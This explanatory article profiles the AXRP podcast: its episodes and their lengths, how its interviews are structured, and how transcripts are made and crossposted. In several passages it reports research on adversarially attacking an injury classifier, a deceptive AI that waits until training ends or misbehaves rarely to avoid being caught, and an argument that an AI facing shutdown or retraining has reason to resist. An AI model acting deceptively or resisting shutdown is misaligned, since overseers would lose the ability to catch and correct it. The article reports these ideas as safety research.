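# AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast: how its interviews run and how its transcripts are published

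## The show, its host and its episodes

AXRP (pronounced "axe-urp"), short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is an interview show about research that aims to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. Daniel Filan, a computer scientist, launched it in December 2020 and hosts it. By August 2026 it had reached episode 50. Most episodes have a single guest and go through that guest's work in detail. Recent ones usually run a little over two hours. Filan publishes edited transcripts on the show's website.

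"X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an existential catastrophe, which Filan describes on the website's home page as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Human extinction is the clearest example, but the definition also covers a future in which people survive and can never recover what they lost. It excludes a disaster that kills millions if civilisation later recovers. In episode 12, an interview with the researcher Paul Christiano, Filan cites a similar, common definition of the danger as something that would incapacitate humanity and limit its possibilities for development (AXRP, 2021).

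The definition is broad enough to include some subjects that a listener might not expect. In episode 46, Tom Davidson discusses how a small group could use AI to take over a large country and lock in its power permanently. The AI in this scenario may do exactly what its owners want, and the harm comes from the permanence of their power.

### The launch, and what counts as a paper

Filan announced the show on 23 December 2020, according to the listing on GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for LessWrong. LessWrong is a public discussion forum where much of the writing on AI risk appears. The announcement also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Only approved members can post there. Both forums have carried the show since then, and Filan collects the transcripts in *AXRP*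 on LessWrong and in a matching collection on the Alignment Forum.

According to the announcement, Filan would interview a researcher about a paper the researcher had written, including its ideas and why they matter. Three episodes were ready. Adam Gleave discussed adversarial policies, which are ways of acting that exploit the weaknesses of another AI system. Rohin Shah discussed how a machine might learn people's biases along with their goals, and Andrew Critch discussed an AI that serves several people who disagree. All three guests were researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). Filan was a PhD candidate there.

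By June 2026, the wording on the home page had become broader, with Filan talking to researchers "about their research". Filan still wrote of "papers" in *About* in January 2026, and the word remained in the feed description, which podcast apps display, in September 2026.

"Research" is the more accurate word, and would have been for years, because some episodes are not about a single paper. Episode 12, from December 2021, covers Christiano's general views on AI risk. In episode 24, Jan Leike explains the plan for a new team at OpenAI, and episode 38.7 is mostly about the Future of Life Institute. The show still runs interviews about single papers, such as one in 2025 with Peter Salib on an article arguing that AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue.

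Episodes have kept to one researcher more consistently than to one paper. Only episodes 27 (Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt) and 36 (Adam Shai and Paul Riechers) have two guests. Four people have returned for a second interview (Vanessa Kosoy, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger and Caspar Oesterheld). The show has had 57 different guests in all.

### The host

Filan's career has kept him close to the people he interviews. He finished his PhD in computer science at Berkeley in 2024. He was a senior research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and then moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous that might be. In February 2026, METR's staff page *Daniel Filan* listed him as working on risk assessment. By June, METR listed him as former staff.

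These jobs have sometimes overlapped with the podcast's content. Filan interviewed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, in July 2024. His interview with the METR researcher David Rein came out in January 2026, a month before that staff page. In September 2024 he used the feed to advertise applications to MATS and added a note, reproduced in Libsyn's *AXRP*, that MATS employed him but was not paying him for the message.

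Finan Adamson edited the show from February 2021 until Jack Garrett took over in March 2022. Garrett also wrote the opening and closing music. Kate Brunotts has been the editor since October 2024.

### Counting the episodes

AXRP has more episodes than its highest episode number, 50. Episode 38 is a series of nine short episodes, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, and there is also an episode 7.5, in which Ajeya Cotra explains a method for forecasting when AI might transform the world. With the other 49 numbered episodes, that makes 59 interviews. The feed held 63 items in September 2026, according to *AXRP*, the show's listing in the podcast directory radio.at.

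The other four items are announcements. In October 2022 Filan introduced a second podcast, *The Filan Cabinet*, for interviews on whatever else interests him. Its first three episodes were on pandemic preparedness, God and cryptocurrency. The remaining three announcements, in February 2023, June 2023 and September 2024, covered topics such as a merchandise store, a listener survey and Patreon, where listeners can pay to support the show.

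Most of the 59 interviews are technical. Several concern interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and others cover mathematical theories of agents or training methods. Episodes on law and politics came later, and the first with "governance" in its title is number 26, with Elizabeth Seger, from November 2023. Since then, Gabriel Weil has proposed changing the law so that people can sue AI companies over near-catastrophes, and Guive Assadi has argued for giving AIs property rights.

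Episode 50, with Eli Lifland, was still the newest in the feed in September 2026. Its audio is dated 2 August 2026, and its transcript, AXRP's *50* (2026), is dated a day later. Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, with two alternative endings, at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The interview covers both the scenario and the forecasting methods behind it.

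### The short series

The nine short episodes came out between 14 November 2024 and 1 March 2025. They run from 15 to 27 minutes, with a median of 22. Together they last about three and a quarter hours, less than the single interview with Salib.

Filan recorded episode 38.0, with Zhijing Jin, at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, a gathering of researchers that the non-profit FAR.AI organises. The show notes (the text published with an episode) for the other eight episodes in the series also link to FAR.AI and the workshop, and several of the guests talk about the event, so Filan very probably recorded the whole series there. The busy conference setting explains why these episodes spend twenty minutes on one or two ideas rather than two hours on a proof.

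The subjects range a little wider than usual. Shakeel Hashim talks about why news coverage of AI is often poor. Joel Lehman discusses how AI could help people flourish, and Filan notes in that episode's description that the podcast usually deals with averting destruction. Episode 39, a full-length interview with Evan Hubinger, appeared on 1 December 2024, between 38.2 and 38.3.

### How long an episode is

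Published figures for the length of the show's episodes differ because they count different items. Play Podcasts' *AXRP*, another directory page, gave a median of 1 hour 47 minutes in June 2026 for all 62 items then in the feed, including announcements and short episodes. Podcast Addict's *AXRP* gave 91 minutes for the 52 items as of February 2025. This appears to be a mean, since those items total a little over 79 hours.

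The eleven interviews from episode 40 to episode 50 have a median length of 2 hours 14 minutes, which is more useful than either earlier number to someone deciding whether to start a recent episode. The shortest is episode 45, in which Samuel Albanie explains Google DeepMind's approach to safety, at 1 hour 15 minutes and 42 seconds according to CastFox. The longest is Salib's, at 3 hours 21 minutes. The table gives the lengths for the whole catalogue, worked out mostly from the durations listed on Play Podcasts.

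| Items | Number | Shortest to longest | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes 1 to 11, and 7.5 | 12 | not listed | about 1h28 (mean) |
| Episodes 12 to 18 | 7 | 1h00 to 2h49 | 1h36 (median) |
| Episodes 19 to 37, and 39 | 20 | 1h41 to 3h52 | about 2h14 (median) |
| Episodes 40 to 50 | 11 | 1h15 to 3h21 | 2h14 (median) |
| Short series, 38.0 to 38.8 | 9 | 15 to 27 minutes | 22 minutes (median) |
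| Announcements | 4 | 1 to 5 minutes | 3 minutes (median) |

The first twelve interviews total about 17 and a half hours. This estimate comes from subtracting the known lengths of the other items from the 50 hours and 21 minutes that Winamp's *AXRP* gives for the first 30 items, up to episode 26.

The directory's median is pulled down to 1 hour 47 minutes because 13 of its 62 items last less than half an hour and the early interviews were shorter. Interviews became longer with episode 19 in February 2023, when Neel Nanda spent 3 hours and 52 minutes on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. That is still the longest episode by a wide margin, but the typical length since then has stayed well above two hours.

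The complete feed, with episode 50, comes to about 104 hours of audio.

### How often episodes appear

Play Podcasts also describes the show as monthly. That is right on average, since the feed gained 62 items in the 62 months from December 2020 to February 2026. However, Filan releases episodes in bursts.

The podcast's feed had 3 new items in 2020, 10 in 2021, 7 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 17 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 4 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2024 total includes four items from the short series and one announcement, but the other twelve are full-length interviews, more than in any other year. Nothing appeared between Seger's episode in November 2023 and 11 April 2024, and then five interviews came out in under four weeks.

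The gaps between episodes grew in 2025. Filan published five short episodes and one long one by the end of March, then nothing until June, when four interviews came out. After Davidson's episode on 7 August, the next appeared on 2 January 2026. Two more followed in February, three days apart. The next gap, from 18 February to 2 August 2026, lasted 165 days, the longest between any two interviews in the show's history.

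An episode's release date is also a weak guide to when it was recorded. If the short series does come from one workshop, its last episode came out at least three and a half months after Filan recorded it. AI changes fast enough that a guest's remarks about the latest models could go out of date in that time.

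## How an interview runs, from first question to last

Episode 17, from August 2022, is a good example to follow from start to finish because it stays close to a single paper. In it, Filan talks to Daniel Ziegler, who at the time led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment lab. Filan greets the listeners, gives Ziegler's background in a sentence, names the paper, and says where to find the links and the transcript. Episodes 40, 44 and 49 begin in much the same way. After this introduction, Filan asks Ziegler to summarise the paper.

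### The paper behind episode 17

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a system that never makes one particular kind of mistake. They were concerned with settings where good average performance is not enough because a single failure could be catastrophic. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Their system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury to any character.

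The researchers trained a second model, a classifier, to estimate the chance that each sentence contained an injury, and left the model that wrote the sentences unchanged. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. This threshold was so strict that the classifier also rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. Filtering barely reduced quality. Contractors preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

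The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries by hand until the classifier scored some as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and people checked the results. In the third, contractors rewrote passages using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and listed substitutes that would lower it.

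After all three rounds, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to fool the classifier with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier's performance on ordinary text did not measurably change. In a test set of 100,033 passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, it missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after.

The work dates from 2022 and used a classifier of 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Redwood then moved on to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures. By episode 27, in April 2024, Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, was discussing AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to.

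### The order of the questions

After the summary, Filan asks whether the paper is relevant to reducing x-risk, and if so, how. Ziegler answers by dividing the alignment problem into two parts, a division he credits to Paul Christiano. The first part is oversight, where the problem is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI's action was good. Filan gives the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and having to reward it for decisions that raise long-run profit, though nobody can be sure which decisions those are. The second part remains even if oversight works perfectly, because careful checking takes too many resources to do every time, and a powerful system might need only a few bad actions to cause irreversible harm. The paper is about this second part.

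Filan next asks what is new about the project, since AI researchers had long talked about training models on their failures. Ziegler points out that most academic work protects image classifiers against tiny changes to a picture, while his team let attackers write anything. The team also aimed for a much lower failure rate than is usual for academic benchmarks.

The interview covers the results before the methods. When Filan asks how good the results were, Ziegler calls them "a little bit disappointing". The paper presents the unchanged error rate on ordinary text as good news, because adversarial training had not made the classifier worse, but Ziegler tells Filan that the team had hoped to make it better. Both descriptions fit the numbers, though only Ziegler's lets a listener judge the project against its original goal.

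The paper also measures success in two ways, by the error rate on ordinary text and by the time an attacker needs, and Filan asks how to weigh them. Ziegler relates each to a way that a deceptive AI, one that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal, might eventually fail. It could wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training. The attack times roughly test for this, since attackers also give the model unusual inputs. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody would catch it in training, which is closer to what the ordinary error rate measures. Filan suggests that the system could also steer events into an unfamiliar situation and fail there. To test this, he proposes letting the generator write sentence after sentence, each building on the last, and counting the injuries in the story. Ziegler thinks this is reasonable, though he expects the stories would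 become peaceful and rather boring.

The interview then covers the attacks, the definition of quality, the training data and a statistical detail. In the part on future work, Ziegler says the definition of injury was too broad and produced many borderline cases. He would now use a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a wider one for training, to leave a safety margin. He would also choose failures that take skill, such as seizing control of a data centre, which a system would not do by accident, whereas a weak classifier can miss an injury just by misunderstanding a sentence.

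The last part is about Redwood, which was under a year old and had about 12 technical staff. Filan asks about its research style and whether its interpretability team had helped the attackers. It had helped a little, according to very early results. Before finishing, Filan asks what he should have asked but didn't, and Ziegler says that Redwood is hiring.

### What the questions do

Filan asks some questions to help listeners who don't know the vocabulary. When Ziegler mentions the alignment tax, Filan interrupts to ask him to "spell out what the alignment tax is". Ziegler explains that it is the capability a system loses when its developers make it safe, and that a high tax tempts developers to cut corners.

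At other points Filan repeats a claim in his own words to check that he has understood it. He sums up the paper's aim as "we're not just going for the first nine of reliability". One nine means 90% reliability, and three nines mean 99.9%. Ziegler agrees but adds that the team wants many more nines than it achieved. Catching all but two of 2,447 injuries is about 99.9% reliability, which would be impressive for many purposes but is far too low for a system that takes millions of actions and must never fail.

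Filan also suggests a different explanation for one of the paper's better results. Strict filtering may have reduced quality so little because continuing a story is an easy task, and "there's only so much sense something can make". Many sentences would do equally well, so the filter can reject many of them. In Go, few moves are good enough to win, and a filter this strict might reject those too. Ziegler agrees, and guesses that on such a task his team could not have been so conservative without a real loss of performance. Ziegler and colleagues ask in the paper for tests of whether the result generalises, and Filan's comparison gives a specific reason why it might not.

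Filan's sharpest challenge is to the team's reasons for not training an AI to attack the classifier. The team reasoned that a model able to find the classifier's mistakes could have served as the classifier itself. Filan tells Ziegler that this "didn't quite make sense to me" because people would label whatever the attacking model produced, and those labels would be new information. Ziegler concedes that the argument was "a little bit overstated", but he still thinks an attacker built from the same base model, with no additional data, should not be able to find failures reliably.

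Filan had evidently read the appendices. He asks about a sorting mistake that left the generator trained largely on fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, and he had looked up which stories came next in the alphabet. Violence in spy stories may differ from violence in *Alice in Wonderland*, so the test might cover only a narrow range of injuries. Ziegler agrees that this is a weakness. The team had made the mistake very early and decided not to correct it because all the data they had collected depended on that generator.

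Filan also admits when he is lost. He had not understood why the team needed a special formula to estimate how often the whole system failed. Ziegler explains that the system keeps drawing sentences until one passes, so a violent prompt gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier passes 0.1% of injurious sentences and 75% of harmless ones. If 2% of the possible continuations of a prompt are injurious, about 1 in 37,000 of the sentences that pass will contain an injury. If 90% are injurious, about 1 in 84 will. An average over random sentences would hide this difference. Ziegler adds that the team used the formula partly for a practical reason, because it had already collected its labels when it realised that the simpler estimate measured the wrong thing.

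In one exchange, Filan asks what the team had tried that did not work well. Ziegler mentions active learning, in which people label the examples that a group of classifiers disagree about. It had worked, in that the classifier learned more from each label, but the team left it out of the paper because they did not think the improvement was large enough to report. Filan compares this with a paper from the previous episode, whose authors had struggled to get active learning to work, and asks what explains the difference. Neither is sure. Filan also misremembers the other paper's method, and he later added a correction to the episode.

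A researcher planning a similar project would want to know about an unreported success like this, but the account is a recollection from conversation, with no figures to check.

### The chapters of episodes 40 to 50

Most of the eleven interviews from episode 40 to episode 50 open by explaining what their subject is, as episode 50 does with "What is AI 2027?" Only three (40, 42 and 44) open with a chapter that has "why" in its title. Episode 17 does not quite follow a research paper's order of motivation, methods, results and open problems, and the later chapter lists fit that order even less well.

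A "why" chapter may begin with a "what" question. In episode 40, Filan (2025) starts the chapter "Why compact proofs" by asking Jason Gross for the idea behind a paper. Gross uses mathematical proofs to measure how well researchers understand a neural network. The better they understand it, the shorter the proof they can write that it performs well. Filan then turns to the purpose. He suggests it could be to measure interpretability research or to get more proofs about neural networks, and asks whether getting more proofs is a large part of it. Gross replies that the project began with that aim but became a way to measure interpretability because proofs about networks are so hard to get.

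In other episodes, the motivation can come quite late. According to the timestamps on radio.at, Oesterheld explains the importance of program equilibrium 24 minutes into episode 49. Davidson spends the first 16 minutes of episode 46 on coups without AI, and the chapter on how bad AI-enabled coups would be starts after 33 minutes. In episode 47, on METR's time horizons, the chapter on why METR measures AI capabilities starts after almost 55 minutes, just past the halfway point.

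The middle of an interview tends to follow the guest's argument and the objections to it. Albanie's episode on Google DeepMind's approach to safety spends half an hour going through the assumptions behind that approach one by one, according to AXRP's show notes. Assadi's episode on the case for AI property rights has chapters on why AIs would not steal from people and on what British settlers did to the Tasmanians. Neither episode has a results chapter, because neither reports an experiment.

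The endings are more regular. Ten of the eleven episodes end with how to follow the guest's work, while episode 47 ends with open questions about time horizons. Several of those ten also have a chapter on follow-up work or next steps shortly before the end.

### Episode 49: a theory built over several papers

In the games that Caspar Oesterheld studies, each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read one another's source code before choosing a move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

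In episode 49, from February 2026, Filan and Oesterheld discuss two of Oesterheld's papers, which follow several decades of earlier work. They spend the first 53 minutes building up the theory before they reach the main idea of the first paper. They start from a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can either add 1 to their own payoff or add 3 to the other player's. Each player does better by taking the 1, whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

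Programs that read each other can escape this. The simplest one cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise, so a single extra space in the other's code would make it defect. A sturdier program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can find the proof, even though their reasoning seems circular. Filan states the theorem himself, from memory, and recalls that for a few years in Berkeley somebody would explain it to you every couple of weeks.

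Oesterheld's first paper uses simulation instead of proof. A program could simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. In his solution, each program cooperates outright with some small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Each level of simulation then has a chance ε of being the last, so the process stops after 1/ε levels on average. Someone who always defects against this program gets 1 + 3ε, compared with 3 from cooperation, so cooperation is better whenever ε is below two thirds.

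The second paper extends this to more players. Filan follows the case where all the programs share the same random numbers, but when he reaches the theorems for private random numbers he tells Oesterheld "that's where I gave up" and asks for a summary. Oesterheld describes three players, one of whom, Alice, occasionally cheats at random. The other two each simulate her with different random numbers, so one may catch her while the other sees nothing wrong, and they cannot punish her together. Filan tries to retell this and adds that a player might mistake a punishment for a betrayal. Oesterheld explains why he doubts this is a problem. After another attempt, Filan understands the main point, that Alice can get away with cheating because the others will not both notice.

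A listener learns why the result holds but would have to read the paper for its exact conditions. Oesterheld says that audio is a poor format for such details.

### Episode 44: an hour on the legal profession

Peter Salib's interview also starts with a prisoner's dilemma but reaches a very different conclusion. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that can pursue long-term plans and whose goals differ from people's. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system therefore has reason to resist, and each side may do best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An agreement not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it, but people and AIs could make many small, enforceable trades.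 The expected gains from future trade would then give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Filan (2025), in *44*, spends more than two hours testing this. He points out that there is no dilemma if one side is sure to win a war, and Salib agrees that the argument applies only to AIs that are neither too weak nor too strong. They also discuss whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib thinks reputation works best in small communities and that trade between strangers needs law behind it. Later Filan asks about an AI that sells a vaccine that kills the buyer five years afterwards. He suggests that trade may not be safe if people cannot check what they are buying. Salib replies that contract law already deals with hidden defects, though imperfectly, and that lawmakers could write different rules for AIs. This is one of the weaker answers in the interview, because a lawsuit would do little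 for a buyer whom the vaccine had already killed.

Filan and Salib discuss legal academia and publishing from 2:18:39 to 3:18:03, nearly a third of the episode. Filan is astonished to learn that students run the leading law journals and choose the articles. "What if they mess it up?" he asks. When Filan realizes that listeners may not share his interest, Salib offers to let him cut the passage. Filan replies, "It's all staying in, we'll provide timestamps". The chapters let him pursue his own interests at length because bored listeners can skip ahead.

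Part of that hour bears on x-risk. Filan asks how a law article could change anything, the same question he asked Ziegler about a machine learning paper. Salib answers that articles supply ideas that officials can use when they decide to act. His example is Lina Khan, who wrote a student article on monopoly power and later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. The discussion of which schools of legal thought get along has much less to do with AI, as Filan admits.

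### What a short episode leaves out

Episodes in the short series don't have time for any of this. In *38.2*, Filan (2024) talks to Jesse Hoogland for about 17 minutes, beginning with Hoogland himself, the workshop where they are recording, and Timaeus, the research organisation he runs. They reach the new paper after 10 minutes and 41 seconds, which leaves Hoogland about six minutes to explain it. The paper measures the complexity of individual parts of a language model as the model learns.

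Filan refers listeners to an earlier full-length episode, number 31 with Daniel Murfet, for the underlying theory. He asks how the method led to the paper's main discovery but does not challenge the result. The episode has no chapters on the paper's limits, follow-up work or how to follow Hoogland's research. Filan ends by asking for the paper's title and thanking his guest.

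## How transcripts are made, corrected and reposted

Filan has published a transcript of every interview and says on the website's home page that the site hosts them. The transcripts of recent episodes (46 to 50) are each dated the same day as the audio or the day after, based on the audio dates on radio.at.

### What a transcript page contains

Filan begins the transcript of episode 1, his interview with Gleave about adversarial policies, with a link to the episode on YouTube and a paragraph summarising the research. The conversation follows, with the speaker's full name in front of every paragraph. The transcript has no headings, timestamps or list of topics, so readers have to scroll or search to find a particular experiment.

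By October 2023, when AXRP published Oesterheld's first interview, the page listed topics under the summary, but the speakers' names still had no timestamps. In recent transcripts, the topics link to headings within the conversation, and every speaker's name has a timestamp to the second. Long answers have another timestamp at each new paragraph, so readers can check the wording of a sentence against the audio in a few seconds. Filan also links to papers and websites where speakers mention them.

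The headings in AXRP's transcripts match the chapters in the show notes, with occasional small differences. For example, episode 50's transcript has the heading "Would misaligned AI kill us?", but the show notes have "AGI" instead of "AI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

The show notes also collect the links in one place. During episode 49, Oesterheld suggests linking to a paper on what makes a fair test of a decision theory. Filan's list of eight items for that episode includes *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, which is probably the paper Oesterheld meant.

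### Who makes the transcripts, and how much they edit

The show's successive editors, Adamson, Garrett and Brunotts, worked on the audio, and Adamson is still the audio consultant. Filan works on the transcripts. Amber Dawn Ace has helped him since August 2022, according to the *About* page.

Filan has not documented how heavily he and Ace edit the text, but the transcripts contain some clues. The one for episode 1 has mistakes that look like mishearings. Gleave describes his training method as "reasonably simple efficient", where he almost certainly said "sample efficient", meaning that it learns from relatively little experience. He later uses the related term "sample inefficient". In another passage, a simulated footballer does "a faint", which should be "a feint", to trick the goalkeeper. One of Gleave's replies appears as "Mm-hmm (affirmative)", a label typical of commercial transcription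 services.

Recent transcripts are cleaner, and square brackets mark some of the changes. Most of these changes only fix grammar or supply a missing word, such as Kokotajlo's surname after "Daniel" in episode 50, but some affect the content. In the same episode, Lifland gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for superintelligence as "[2030]". The brackets show that someone added or changed the year, but readers have to check the audio to find out what Lifland said.

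The transcripts are only lightly edited. Someone must have removed most of the "ums" from either the recording or the text, because there are almost none, but the speakers still interrupt each other, abandon sentences and say "I don't know" while they think. This makes the text slower to read than an article, but it preserves how sure people sounded. If an editor rewrote Oesterheld's hesitant explanation of his theorems as confident prose, readers might trust the explanation more than he did.

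While Filan was still a PhD student, a listener asked him for a transcript of an episode of his second podcast, *The Filan Cabinet*. He replied in a forum comment that AXRP's transcripts take a lot of time to become what he considers "not embarrassingly bad". For the second podcast, he preferred to release more episodes with less polish. He estimated that a transcript would cost him about $270 and take two to four hours of work.

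A reader then offered to produce a transcript for at most $200, and Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, offered to pay. The work took far more effort than the transcriber expected. Speech-recognition software produced a first draft, which the transcriber went through by hand, keeping every filler word. The result was so hard to read that it needed another round of editing. The transcriber found it hardest to convey accurately what the speakers meant, because their literal words were full of repetition, mumbling and broken grammar.

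### What an episode costs

Filan's estimate is similar to what another interviewer paid. *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, an earlier conversation with the guest of episode 50, took about $300 and four hours to edit and another $140 to transcribe, according to the interviewer. The recording took an hour and a half. The interviewer was unsure whether the transcript was worth it and asked readers how important it had been to them.

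In April 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave AXRP $44,802 for 18 episodes, according to the fund's grants page. That is about $2,490 an episode. If an AXRP transcript costs roughly the $270 that Filan estimated for his other podcast, not counting his own hours, it would take up about a tenth of that amount.

### The correction to episode 49

At 2:00:06 in episode 49, Oesterheld answers a question about programs that simulate one another. He later decided his answer was wrong. Each program works through a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and stops at the first number below a small threshold ε. If all the programs share a list, they stop at the same point and their simulations agree.

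Filan wonders what would happen if he and Oesterheld used different public lists. He guesses it would not be too bad as long as both programs eventually stopped. Oesterheld replies that they would stop where both lists have the signal to halt.

In his correction, Oesterheld explains that each program would run its simulations on its own list and stop in the usual way. Everyone's behaviour would be coordinated within each program's simulations, but the two programs would be acting on different simulations. For example, if ε is 0.1, each program would stop after 10 numbers on average, but if the lists were independent, the two would stop at the same point only about 5% of the time. If the programs had to wait until both lists fell below ε at once, they would go through 100 numbers on average.

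This difference matters because Filan is trying to find out how much the players need to agree on beforehand. Just over a minute after the wrong answer, he tells Oesterheld that he "may be a little bit less concerned" about this, partly because they have also discussed how people in real repeated games muddle through to a compromise. But the corrected answer should have made him more concerned, because players with separate lists lose the coordination that the paper's best results depend on. Oesterheld explains the problem himself about 14 minutes later, when he calls the simulated history "complete fiction" if the players do not share their random numbers, but anyone who stopped listening before then would be misled.

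People who only listen to the episode will hear the wrong answer and may never learn that it was wrong, because Oesterheld's correction is in the show notes, between the transcript link and the chapter list. The note there only makes sense to someone who goes back to 2:00:06. In the transcript, the correction appears in square brackets straight after the answer, where it is hard to miss. Filan left the original answer in place, so the text still matches the recording.

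In May 2026, three months after episode 49 was released, the Alignment Forum's collection still ended at episode 48. Filan had either not crossposted episode 49 or not added it to the collection, so people who follow the show through its crossposts may not have seen it. The forum version of an episode is a separate copy, so he has to make any later correction in both places.

### The copies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

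Crossposting had been routine until then. Filan posted the transcript of every interview up to episode 47 on LessWrong, and episode 48 is in the Alignment Forum's collection. Episode 50 came out after May. Episode 7.5 is missing from the collections on both sites, but it is on GreaterWrong's page for posts tagged AXRP.

Most of the transcripts appear on both forums. In January 2026, LessWrong's collection had 55 episodes, 48 of them marked as also being on the Alignment Forum. The seven without the mark were 26, 28, 38.1, 38.4, 38.7, 38.8 and 46. Their subjects include governance, legal liability, journalism and coups, which fit poorly on a forum for technical alignment research. However, Filan has not consistently kept such subjects off the Alignment Forum, since Salib's interview about legal rights for AIs has the mark. The Alignment Forum's own collection also lists all seven, so it doesn't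 reliably show which episodes Filan posted there.

Readers on these sites vote posts up or down, and the votes of established users count for more. The 55 episodes on LessWrong had a median score of 22 points in January. The lowest was 9, for Adrià Garriga-Alonso's short episode on detecting AI scheming. LessWrong's tag page for the show lists Murfet's interview on singular learning theory first, with 72 points, followed by Shlegeris and Greenblatt's on AI control, with 69. These two also lead on the Alignment Forum, where the AI control interview has 38 points and Murfet's has 37. The median there is 13. Filan's announcement of the podcast has 54 points on LessWrong, and only four episodes have scored higher.

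Few of the transcripts start a discussion. In January, 33 of the 55 had no comments. The first eleven episodes drew 46 comments, while the 18 posts from episode 38.0 to episode 47 drew one. The drop does not show that the audience has shrunk, because people can listen in a podcast app or read at axrp.net without visiting the forum. A two-hour conversation may also be harder to reply to than a short post that makes a single claim.

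In March 2021, Ben Pace of the LessWrong team organised a party where people could watch and discuss Kosoy's first interview, on a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism. His post about the party drew the liveliest discussion of any episode, with 45 comments, almost as many as the first eleven transcripts put together. The interview's own transcript has 12, the most of any transcript. A set time and other people to talk to seem to have encouraged more discussion than the text alone.

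### Reading instead of listening

Reading a transcript takes a little over half as long as listening to the interview. GreaterWrong's estimated reading times for the 56 interviews up to episode 47 add up to about 52 hours, while the audio lasts about 96 hours. The table compares reading and listening times for some of the longer and more recent episodes.

| Episode | Audio | Estimated reading time | Reading time as a share of audio |
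|---|---|---|---|
| 19, Neel Nanda | 3h52 | 117 minutes | 50% |
| 40, Jason Gross | 2h36 | 89 minutes | 57% |
| 44, Peter Salib | 3h21 | 103 minutes | 51% |
| 45, Samuel Albanie | 1h15 | 40 minutes | 53% |
| 46, Tom Davidson | 2h05 | 68 minutes | 54% |
| 47, David Rein | 1h47 | 46 minutes | 43% |

The shares differ mainly because some conversations have more words per minute. Christiano's interview takes the longest to read, at 126 minutes, although its recording is more than an hour shorter than Nanda's. The estimates presumably assume a steady reading speed, which is unrealistic for the harder episodes, since few people could follow Oesterheld's three-player games as quickly as Salib's account of law journals.

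Text also suits technical material because a reader can go back over a definition or search for a term, which is awkward in a podcast app. In episode 1, Filan urges listeners to look up videos of Gleave's simulated robots, because podcasts are bad at conveying images. Someone reading at a computer can open the videos before continuing. When a LessWrong user mentioned an AXRP episode about a research group but had not listened to it, Filan replied that a transcript was available for anyone who would rather read.

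Subscribers to the website's RSS feed receive new transcripts. The home page links to *Guess That AXRP*, a game in which players guess which episode a random sentence from the archive came from.

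## How AXRP differs from AI podcasts for a wider audience

In March 2025, METR published a chart of how quickly AI models were getting better at long tasks. It became one of the best-known graphs in AI, and several podcasts, including AXRP, invited METR's researchers to explain it. Readers can therefore compare what different hosts ask about the same research.

### The 50% time horizon

The chart shows the 50% time horizon of each leading model. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

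METR finds that length by fitting a logistic curve to the results, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a person needs time t for a task and the model's horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% on tasks four times as long.

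GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes is how long a person needs for tasks that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing. GPT-5 itself needs less time, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people. The even chance is an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start with no background knowledge, like a new employee, so someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

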